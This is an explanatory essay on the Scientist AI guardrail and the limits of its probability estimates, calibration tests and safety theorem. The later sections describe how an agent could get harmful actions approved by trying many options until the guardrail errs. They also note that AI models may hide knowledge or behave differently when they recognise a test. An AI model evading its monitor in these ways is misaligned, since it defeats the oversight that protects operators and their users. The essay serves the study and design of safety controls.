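Bengio and colleagues tested the 2024 bounds on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Each of the ten options had ten features, which were randomly present or absent. A hidden list specified which features were valuable. An option's reward was the number of valuable features it had, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists counted as a theory, and all were equally likely at the start.

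If a reward exceeded a set level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The level was roughly the average reward of the best option, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicted with safety. An episode lasted at most 25 choices, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes. They compared four kinds of guardrail at several thresholds:

- **Known truth.** A guardrail that knew the true theory almost eliminated explosions at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.1 it still allowed many. If every choice had a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%.
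- **Posterior average.** This guardrail had no explosions at low thresholds but frequent ones at higher thresholds. It generally earned less reward than the one that knew the truth.
- **Cautious set.** With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Intermediate values performed much like the posterior average.
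- **Largest product.** The i.i.d. rule was about as conservative as the cautious set with a small α, although the experiment violated its assumptions.

In this experiment, the cautious set was not clearly better than simple averaging. The theorem guarantees that the set avoids underestimates with probability at least 1 − 1,024α, which is useful only if α is below about 0.001. Values that small are probably in the range where the guardrail rejected nearly everything.

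At larger values of α, the guardrail avoided underestimating the probability of harm much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a real harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The overall success rate hid these failures, and an average calibration error can hide failures in the same way.

With only 1,024 theories, a computer can calculate the posterior exactly, as Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. The experiment therefore tested the decision rules without any error from approximating the posterior.

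### Harm with and without an answer

The 2026 design for the Scientist AI uses a different rule. Its guardrail queries the Predictor twice about a harm H in a context c, once on the assumption that the system releases an answer and once on the assumption that it withholds the answer. Bengio and colleagues define the added risk as

logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold)),

where logit p is the log-odds of p. If this difference reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. The "do" means that the Predictor treats the release as an intervention and not as a clue. In a system that usually releases only safe answers, the news that it had released one would be reassuring, but that is no reason to think that releasing this answer is safe.

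The comparison isolates the risk that the answer adds. Suppose a failing disk already creates a 0.30 chance of losing customer records, and a script would raise it to 0.31. A plain threshold of 0.2 would block the script, even though it raises the log-odds of loss by only 0.05. The rule applies only when withholding the answer is the safe default. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where abstaining is itself risky, such as delaying an urgent security patch, would need a separate analysis.

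For small probabilities, a change in log-odds measures the relative increase in risk. A guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 1 would block an answer that raised the risk from one in a million to three in a million, a change of 1.1. It would allow an answer that raised the risk from 0.4 to 0.6, a change of 0.8. Adding a threshold on the probability scale would block the second answer too.

Small increases can also accumulate. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment and assume that a guardrail using P_n itself would stay within it. They say developers of a real system would have to show how the limit for each answer relates to the overall limit. One option is to set a fixed risk budget and have each release use up a share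 of it.

### Small errors in probability, large errors in risk

Suppose P_n gives a harm a probability of 10⁻³ and the Predictor returns 10⁻⁵. The probabilities differ by less than 0.001, but their log-odds differ by 4.6. The margin in Claim 4.18 concerns the difference in probability, so this error is within a bound of δ = 0.001.

Such an error can make the log-odds guardrail fail. Suppose P_n gives the harm a probability of 10⁻⁵ if the system withholds an answer and 10⁻³ if the system releases it, but the Predictor returns 10⁻⁵ for both queries. The computed log-odds are then the same in both cases, so the guardrail allows the release, although it raises the odds of harm a hundredfold. To keep the log-odds within 0.1 of the correct value, the Predictor's error must be below about 10⁻⁴ when the probability is near 10⁻³, and below about 10⁻⁷ when it is near 10⁻⁶.

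Training with an ordinary loss does little to make the Predictor this precise. When the correct probability is 10⁻³, returning 10⁻⁵ adds an average of only about one millionth to the Brier score and 0.0036 nats to the log loss. Returning 0.54 when the correct probability is 0.5 adds about as much to the log loss.

The 2026 design also limits probabilities to a range from ε to 1 − ε before taking log-odds, to avoid infinite values. If ε were 10⁻⁴, a rise in risk from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ would count as no change.

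If the Predictor understates the odds of harm by the same factor in both queries, the errors cancel and the difference in log-odds is still correct. For example, if P_n gives 10⁻³ and 10⁻² while the Predictor returns 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, both differences are 2.3. This protects the guardrail from errors in estimating the background risk. But if the Predictor misses how an answer would cause harm, only the estimate for releasing it will be too low, so the difference will be too small.

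The pull towards 50% that Zhu and Griffiths found in language models doesn't cancel either. It makes a guardrail with a plain probability threshold below 0.5 more likely to block an answer, but it can make a guardrail with a threshold on the change in log-odds more likely to release one. Suppose an answer raises the risk of harm from 0.001 to 0.1, a change of 4.7 in log-odds. A predictor that returns 0.8θ + 0.1 instead of the probability θ would give 0.1008 and 0.18, a change of only 0.67, so a guardrail with a log-odds threshold of 1 would release the answer.

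### Why outcomes can't confirm a tiny risk

If each trial has a probability p of causing harm and the trials are independent, the probability of no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 harmless trials, the risk could still be 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials if none causes harm, and about 4.7 million if one does.

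Refuting an estimate that is far too low takes many fewer trials. Suppose the Predictor estimates each action's risk of harm at 10⁻⁵ and the real risk is 10⁻³. A tester who runs 3,000 trials has a 95% chance of seeing at least one harm. If the Predictor were right, that chance would be only 3%. The tester can run these trials when the harm is deleting files on a copied server, but not when the harm must never happen even once.

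In 1993, the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem in claims of ultra-high dependability. A critical aircraft system, for example, may be required to fail catastrophically no more than about once in 10⁹ hours. Testing one copy for that long would take about 114,000 years. They showed that if engineers know little about a system in advance, a system that has run for t hours without failure has only about an even chance of surviving another t hours.

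The same result follows for trials if every risk from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n harmless trials, the probability that the next m are also harmless is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

which is about one half when m = n. A guardrail that has handled a million dangerous requests without a disaster would thus have roughly a 50% chance of handling the next million without one. Strong prior evidence could justify more confidence, but that evidence would have to come from something other than the clean record.

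Littlewood and Strigini also warned against assuming that separately developed programs fail independently. Two guardrails that each miss one dangerous action in 1,000 will together miss one in a million only if their failures are independent. If the second misses 10% of the actions that get past the first, the pair misses one in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from more common events

Testers can estimate a rare risk by breaking it into more common steps. Suppose a disaster requires a script to point at the live database, a backup to fail, and an operator to ignore a warning. If each step has a probability of 0.01 given the ones before it, the total risk is 10⁻⁶, and testers can estimate each step's probability from a few thousand trials. But if every estimate is half the real value, the calculated total is one-eighth of the real risk. The calculation also leaves out any route to disaster that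 the testers didn't think of.

Importance sampling draws the dangerous cases more often and then weights the results to correct for this. Suppose a decisive hypothesis has a probability of 0.001. A sampler can include it in half of its draws and multiply each of those results by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Bengio's proposal to sample hypotheses on the assumption that an action causes harm would direct the search in a similar way. Importance sampling greatly reduces random error, but the correction needs the hypothesis's real probability. If the network gives the hypothesis a probability of 10⁻⁹, a weight calculated from that figure reproduces the network's mistake.

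A tester can also extrapolate from smaller harms. Suppose that out of 10,000 scripts, 100 lose more than 10 records and 10 lose more than 100 records. Losses ten times as large are then ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the probability that a script loses more than 100,000 records is 10⁻⁶. However, a count of 10 is compatible with a true average from about 5 to 18. Even if the count of 100 were exact, the extrapolated probability could be anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵. The pattern may also not continue, because a script that wipes a whole database probably does so for a different reason than one that loses a few records.

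### How well calibrated guard models are

Companies already use guard models, which classify requests to a chatbot and its replies as safe or unsafe. Of the existing systems whose calibration has been measured, these are the closest to the Scientist AI's guardrail, although they usually judge text rather than the consequences of actions. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error was 14.4% for requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Many of the models gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence.

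ECE varied widely around these averages. The original Llama-Guard's ECE was 9.0% on one set of requests and 68.1% on another. On requests written to get around safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. A model that classifies well may therefore still give probabilities that are too inaccurate for setting a margin.

A model with low overall calibration error can also miss many harms. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general language models and guard models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Of the five general models ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error, 0.127, yet it missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% but flagged 85% of the harmless ones. The guard models raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated on average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and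 ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all of a model's log-odds by a constant T fitted to labelled examples. For the six general models, Hu found values of T between 2.7 and 9.0, and the correction reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It doesn't change how a model ranks items or which ones it flags at a threshold of 0.5, but it has a large effect on small probabilities. With T = 4, an estimate of 10⁻⁵ becomes 0.05. The same correction would divide every difference in log-odds by four, so a developer who applied it to the 2026 guardrail would also have to lower the threshold.

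Newer guard models can be better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its LLaDA-Guard model. It also measures how often a model is wrong with more than 90% confidence, which matters more for a guardrail than the average error. LLaDA-Guard did well on both measures, while Qwen3Guard, a strong classifier, did considerably worse.

A guard model's scores can also be too close to 0 or 1 for an operator to set a safety margin. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of the scores from a guard that reasons before answering were practically 0 or 1. When limited to flagging at most 1% of harmless content, it kept about a tenth of its ability to find harmful content. A guard that gave only a label had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, and its scores were spread out enough for an operator to adjust the threshold.

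None of these results shows whether a model can distinguish a risk of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁵. Benchmarks with a few thousand examples are too small to test that, and they contain a far higher proportion of harmful items than a guardrail would normally process.

### The price of a wider margin

A margin in log-odds has to cover errors in both of the guardrail's queries. Suppose the designers want to block any answer for which the added risk under P_n is 1 or more. If each estimate can be off by 0.2, their difference can be off by 0.4, so the designers should lower the threshold to 0.6. If each can be off by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0, and the guardrail blocks every answer that doesn't appear to reduce the risk. With an error of 4.6, as in the earlier example, the guardrail could safely allow almost nothing.

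Developers can base the margin on measured error. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) does this for neural networks that predict whether a robot steered by camera images will stay safe. It uses conformal prediction, which sets a bound from errors measured on separate data. The bounds were designed to cover 95% of calibration errors, and in tests they covered slightly more. But they limit the average error within a group of similar forecasts, so a single forecast can be much further off.

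Wider margins also cause needless refusals, which matter more when harm is rare. Hu weighs the two kinds of mistake with the formula

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. In Hu's tests, Gemma-2-9B flagged 27.2% of harmless items and missed 7.5% of harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% and missed 54.1%. If those rates held for a million items of which 1,000 were harmful, the results would be:

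| Model | Harmless items blocked | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | about 272,000 | 75 |
| OLMo-2-7B | about 98,000 | 541 |

Gemma would catch 466 more harmful items but add about 174,000 refusals, or 373 for each extra harmful item caught. It would be the better choice only if a miss were more than 373 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true when a miss means losing a customer database, but it isn't true of a mildly rude message.

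Refusals are especially disruptive for AI agents, because one blocked step can stop a whole task. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of harmless steps, an agent has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without interruption. At 0.1%, the chance is 90%. Operators who find the interruptions intolerable may raise the threshold or turn the guardrail off, and so lose the protection the wide margin was meant to provide.

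The 2024 bounds may remain overcautious however much data is collected, because some simple theories may fit all of it and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues list this as another open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour could help to limit it.

### A separate estimate of the error

A single margin for all queries has to be wide enough for the worst of them. Bengio and colleagues suggest an estimator of the Predictor's error, which would let the margin vary from one decision to the next. If the estimated error were 0.1 in log-odds for a familiar clean-up script and 3 for an unfamiliar one, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 could allow the first script if its measured added risk was below 0.9 and block the second. The 2026 paper mentions this idea in one sentence as future work and gives no design.

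Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, trained or prompted separate models to predict whether an existing guard model's decisions were correct. They used 13 datasets and always tested on one that the predicting model hadn't seen. The method worked best on the weakest guard, Granite Guardian. Its decisions were correct 58% of the time, while the best separate model judged correctly whether to trust them 84% of the time. The gains were smaller for better guards and varied a lot between datasets.

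The separate models ranked decisions better than they estimated the probability of a mistake. The lowest average ECE was 0.206, so their probabilities were typically off by about 20 percentage points or more. Keeping only the decisions that the best-performing models rated most reliable could still reduce the error rate to 10%, but that left only 24% to 36% of the decisions, depending on the guard. The rest would have to go to a slower check or a human reviewer.

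LawZero's estimator would have a harder task. Faulkner and colleagues had labels showing whether each training decision was right. To train an estimator of the approximation gap, developers would need examples of the gap, which they can measure exactly only where they know P_n. The estimator could also miss the same hypotheses as the Predictor, particularly if both learned from the same data. It would then report a small error for an estimate that was badly wrong.

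Even a poorly calibrated estimator could help select which actions the guardrail sends for further checks. But developers couldn't use it to find the value of δ needed for a guaranteed margin unless they had also established a limit on its error.

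## Whether test results carry over to deployment

An estimate of the Predictor's error helps a guardrail only if it holds for the dangerous queries. A test measures the error on the queries it contains, and LawZero's accuracy argument promises a small error on nearly all the queries the Predictor meets in use. A few disastrous exceptions are compatible with both. If 20 queries in a million concern actions that would cause a disaster, the probability that a random test of 10,000 queries contains none of them is

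(1 − 0.00002)^10,000 ≈ 0.82.

A tester would need about 150,000 queries for a 95% chance of including even one of the 20 queries, and would then have to recognise it and work out the right answer. Even if the Predictor's estimates were off by 0.5 on all 20, its average error would rise by only 0.00001, which is too little to notice.

Bengio and colleagues try to offset this during training. They give safety-relevant queries, the harm queries the guardrail uses, at least a share τ of the weight in the training objective. Since no query has a negative loss, the average loss on these queries is at most 1/τ times the overall loss, or ten times when τ = 0.1. A tester can weight a test in the same way. But if 100,000 of the million queries are safety-relevant, the 20 disastrous ones are still only one in 5,000 of that group.

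How far a test result carries over depends on how much the queries in deployment differ from those in the test. If no query is more than K times as common in deployment as in the test, and the Predictor is badly wrong on a share β of test queries, then it is badly wrong on at most Kβ of deployment queries. With β = 0.001 and K = 10, this limit is 1%. With K = 1,000 it is 100%, so the test guarantees nothing about deployment. K can become this large if the queries change after the test, or if an AI agent looks for actions that the Predictor misjudges.

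### Changes after the test

LawZero's accuracy assumption covers whatever queries the system faces in deployment, so a change in the queries after launch doesn't contradict it. But nobody can sample those queries before launch to check the assumption.

The world can change as well as the questions. Suppose that a month after the test, a company stops backing up one of its servers. A clean-up script that was harmless in the test would now permanently destroy records. P_n takes the missing backup into account if the query's context mentions it, but otherwise even P_n will be out of date. Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events are the same ones that produced the past data. That is reasonable here, because deleting the only copy of a file has always meant losing it, but a network can still apply a familiar mechanism badly in an unfamiliar setting.

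The Scientist AI's design also involves a shift between training and use. Most training records are communication acts, while the guardrail's queries are about facts, and outside mathematics and science the data contain few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to consider whether a claim is true whenever a record reports that someone made it. This trains the Predictor to assign probabilities to factual statements on any subject people write about.

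They accept that developers will have to test whether this practice is enough. They suggest asking a question both in factual form and as a report of what someone said, rewording and translating queries, and asking factual questions on subjects that appeared in training mostly as claims. These tests need few outcomes, but they would mainly reveal misunderstandings of a query rather than errors in estimating a risk that the Predictor has understood.

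Calibration often gets worse when the data change. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained image and text classifiers and tested them on altered data, such as photographs with increasing blur or noise. For every method they tried, the probabilities became less reliable as the alterations grew. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't mean good calibration on altered data. Temperature scaling fitted to the original data worked for small changes but did worse than other methods for large ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks gave the most reliable probabilities on altered data.

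The transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained to imitate Bayes' rule had a similar problem with sequences longer than those in training, though they were much smaller and simpler than a Predictor would be. One version became slightly less accurate on the longer sequences, and another failed badly. Someone who tested them only on sequences of the training length would have had good reason to accept both.

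Retraining also limits how long a test result stays valid. When developers add new records and train again, they change both P_n and Q, so the new Predictor may make mistakes that the old one didn't. They would have to repeat the tests with fresh questions for each version.

### Agents that search for approved actions

An agent doesn't need to intend harm to find the Predictor's mistakes. It only needs to keep trying until the guardrail allows something. Imagine an agent with 100 ways to finish a task, each with a 30% risk of losing customer records. The Predictor's log-odds are right on average but contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk of 20% or more. It would wrongly allow a randomly chosen action only about 1.55% of the time. The probability that it allows at least one of the 100 is

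1 − (1 − 0.0155)^100 ≈ 0.79.

With 300 options, the probability is 99%. Submitting only the action with the lowest estimate causes the same problem. The lowest of 100 estimates would typically be about 19%, although that action's real risk is still 30%.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. An exact posterior avoids it as long as the agent's choice depends only on information already in the query. If P_n gives an action a 19% risk, choosing the action because of that estimate adds no new information, so the estimate remains 19%. In the example, the agent exploits the approximation gap.

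P_n loses this protection if the agent knows something that the query leaves out. If P_n gives each of 1,000 actions a 1% risk of harm and ten are harmful, the estimates are calibrated, but an agent that can identify those ten and wants the harm will submit only them. The guardrail could reduce this problem by including in the context the fact that an untrusted agent chose the action and the number of others it tried first. P_n could then account for the evidence that this choice provides. Tests would also need to check whether a trained Predictor does this well.

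Experiments show that selection can turn a fairly good estimator into a misleading one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated one model's scores for chatbot answers as the truth and trained other models to predict those scores. They then selected answers that these models rated highly, or trained a chatbot to produce them. As they optimised harder, the predicted scores kept rising, but the true scores rose at first and then fell. In chess, Fluri and colleagues found many more large failures by searching for them than by random sampling.

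In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio accepted that a separately trained agent could find a loophole in the guardrail, particularly if it had data on which actions the guardrail had rejected. He called the completely adversarial case "hopeless", because no guardrail is perfect. He suggested having the Predictor estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the guardrail can reject an action when the answer is unreliable. He also suggested training the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and avoiding optimising the agent where the guardrail is uncertain.

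Joint training may well help with the agent LawZero hopes to build later, but it isn't available for the first planned product, which is supposed to check commercial systems that other companies have trained. For that product, the guardrail has to rely on the Predictor's estimate of its own error. An agent that searches long enough may find actions for which the Predictor underestimates both the risk and its own error.

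### LawZero's safety theorem

In a separate argument from LawZero, Bengio and colleagues claim that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors would let a long harmful plan pass the guardrail. Such a plan might need thousands of approvals, so the Predictor would have to underestimate harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way.

Let H be a harmful event that the designers specify. P_n gives one probability to H if the system releases answers through a guardrail that uses Q, and another if the system withholds every answer. They call Q dangerous if the log-odds of H are higher in the first case by more than a limit, A_safe. Training involves random choices and can therefore produce many different Predictors. The authors group all possible Predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss and define two quantities:

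- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are random, before training.
- C_bad is a limit on the factor by which training can raise that share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step t,

Pr(Q_t is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Within each band, training multiplies the share of dangerous Predictors by at most C_bad, so the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. Since this holds in every band, it also holds for the average over the bands. For example, if at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies this share by at most 1,000, then the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

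As with the accuracy argument, most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. For R_shell, Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severely harming 100 healthy users might require 100 wrongly approved replies to each, or 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is 0.01^10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) similarly argues that Predictors with goals fill an exponentially small part of the space of all Predictors.

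The 2026 paper also gives a geometric version of the argument. Treat a Predictor's errors as a point with one coordinate for each of d queries, and suppose that a harmful plan depends on m of them. If the errors are equally likely to point in any direction, an average share r = m/d of the total squared error falls on those m queries. The probability that the share is at least v, for v above r, is at most

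exp{ −(d/2) [ v log(v/r) + (1 − v) log((1 − v)/(1 − r)) ] }.

If 10,000 of a million queries matter for the plan, r is 1%, and the probability that the share reaches 2% is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

The case for a small C_bad is that being dangerous gives a Predictor no advantage in training, because the objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions are not allowed to depend on what happens when anyone uses the answers. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident, if some feature it does respond to is more common among them. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be too small to offset the rarity of dangerous Predictors, but they don't prove it.

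The paper also describes how to look for evidence against its argument. Developers would train many Predictors from different random starting points, sort them by loss, and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. According to the paper, finding none would not confirm the claim without a structural argument or properly calibrated sampling from the bands. A method that adds noise during training might help with the sampling. The paper also suggests checking whether gradients, curvature or other features available to the optimiser indicate which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they do so reliably, C_bad could be large.

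The protocol would be hard to carry out at scale. After 100 training runs with no dangerous Predictor, the real rate could still be about 3%, and nobody can afford 100 runs of a frontier-sized model. The definition of "dangerous" also uses P_n's own probability of harm, which testers know only in artificial worlds. Experiments in such worlds would still be informative, because a high rate of dangerous Predictors there would weaken the argument in general.

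### Objections to the safety argument

80000_Hours (2026) notes in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice. That page accompanies an April 2026 interview, three months before the paper presenting the theorem, and other public criticism addresses even earlier versions of the design. But several objections also apply to the theorem.

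Some harms take only one mistake, such as approving a script that deletes a customer database. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computing power, and their argument for a small R_shell concerns harms that a single wrong prediction is unlikely to cause. If a guardrail has a 1% chance of missing each of 20 disastrous actions, and the misses are independent, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one, even if the theorem gives a safe result.

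Many errors can also have one cause. In the chatbot example, the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes from treating the 10,000 errors as independent, but a network computes all its answers with the same weights. If one Predictor in a million in some band treats slow persuasion as harmless, that one mistake may cause all 10,000 errors, and R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶. This is still small, but the safety of the system would then depend heavily on C_bad.

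Training can strongly favour a particular mistake even if nothing in the objective rewards it. All eight of Dalal and colleagues' networks, for example, failed in nearly the same way. If an easy but incomplete method of predicting harm misses a whole class of dangers, most training runs may arrive at that method. The resulting mistake is honest, even though its effects are coordinated. It still counts as dangerous under the theorem if it adds enough risk, because the definition doesn't depend on the cause. The argument that dangerous Predictors are rare is much less convincing for mistakes of this kind than for deception that looks deliberate.

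The paper acknowledges another weakness in the geometric argument, which fails if the dangerous errors lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. Return to the million queries, of which 10,000 matter for a harmful plan, and suppose that the loss penalises squared errors on those 10,000 only a hundredth as much as other errors. Predictors with the same loss can then have much larger errors on them. In a typical Predictor, the share of the squared error on those queries would be

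(100 × 10,000) / (100 × 10,000 + 990,000) ≈ 0.50,

instead of 0.01. A share of 2%, which was almost impossible before, would now be normal.

This is a realistic concern for rare harms, since ordinary losses hardly penalise a Predictor for underestimating them. The requirement to put more training weight on safety-relevant queries should help, but developers would need to check that these errors then raise the loss substantially. They can check this in small worlds by adding a known underestimate of a rare risk to a Predictor and measuring how much the loss rises.

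Another objection is that the Predictor's answers may not reflect all the knowledge in its network. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and critics of earlier versions of the Scientist AI argued that it can't avoid solving this problem. Bengio accepts that the design doesn't fully solve it, and says that the system may withhold knowledge but won't lie. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also conceded that the network could contain beliefs that aren't in natural language.

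Withholding knowledge is harmless if the Predictor then answers "unknown" and the guardrail blocks the action. It is more dangerous when the harm is rare, because the Predictor may instead answer with the low base rate. If only 1% of scripts lose records, a Predictor that fails to use what its network has detected about a script may return 0.01, and the guardrail will let the script run. Bengio and colleagues note that hidden knowledge doesn't violate epistemic caution, which concerns only the answers. But if P_n gives a risk of 0.4, the answer of 0.01 is itself a failure of caution at a level such as ρ = 0.1.

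LawZero replies that the Explainer has to put its reasoning into statements, to which the Predictor gives probabilities. A misleading explanation would tend to contradict other statements, and training penalises contradictions. This should make it harder for a Predictor to hide a consistent deception, though less so if the explanation omits a danger. Many current AI models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which is a reason to make test queries indistinguishable from real ones.

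### Targeted tests, monitoring and abstention

Testers are more likely to find disastrous queries if they look where mistakes would matter. Suppose a reviewer can pick out 1,000 of the million queries, and those 1,000 include 15 of the 20 disastrous ones. Checking them all would find 15, while testing 10,000 queries at random would find 0.2 on average. Testers could also have an AI agent search for harmful actions that the guardrail approves, using copied servers where they can see what each action does. The result depends on how much searching is done, so if one agent finds no loophole in 1,000 attempts, another might still find one in a million attempts.

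Targeted tests are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how many remain. The five disastrous queries that the reviewer overlooked are probably unusual, and the Predictor may also judge such queries less accurately. Testers still need a random sample of the other queries to set an upper limit on the remaining failures. If they check 10,000 and find no serious error, the 95% upper limit is about 300 serious errors per million, far above the five that could cause a disaster.

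Monitoring after launch uses real queries, so operators don't have to guess what they will be. Operators can compare new queries with tested ones to notice a shift before any outcomes are known, and can audit a random sample of the actions that the guardrail allows. But audits can be slow to find a problem. Suppose a change makes one in 1,000 approved actions harmful in a way that only an audit reveals, and operators audit 1% of approvals. They need about 3,000 audits for a 95% chance of finding a harmful action. By then the guardrail has approved 300,000 actions, about 300 of them harmful. This may be tolerable if the losses are small and repairable, but not if the harm must never happen even once.

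Abstention can prevent the first harm, because the guardrail blocks an action whenever the Predictor's answer seems unreliable. Bengio and colleagues recommend this when approximation error is large or the meaning of a query is unclear. It works only if the system detects the unreliable answers and doing nothing is safe. An agent that searches through many options may also still find a harmful one that gets through. In the example with 100 risky options, suppose a check for unreliable answers independently catches 90% of the actions the guardrail would wrongly allow. The agent's chance of getting one through falls from 79% to 14%, but with 1,000 options it is 79% again.

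Operators can therefore also limit the number of attempts. If the agent in that example gets only five, its chance of success is about 7.5% even without the check for unreliable answers. The limit works only if the guardrail counts slightly altered versions of an action as further attempts at the same task, and the agent has no copy of the guardrail to practise on.
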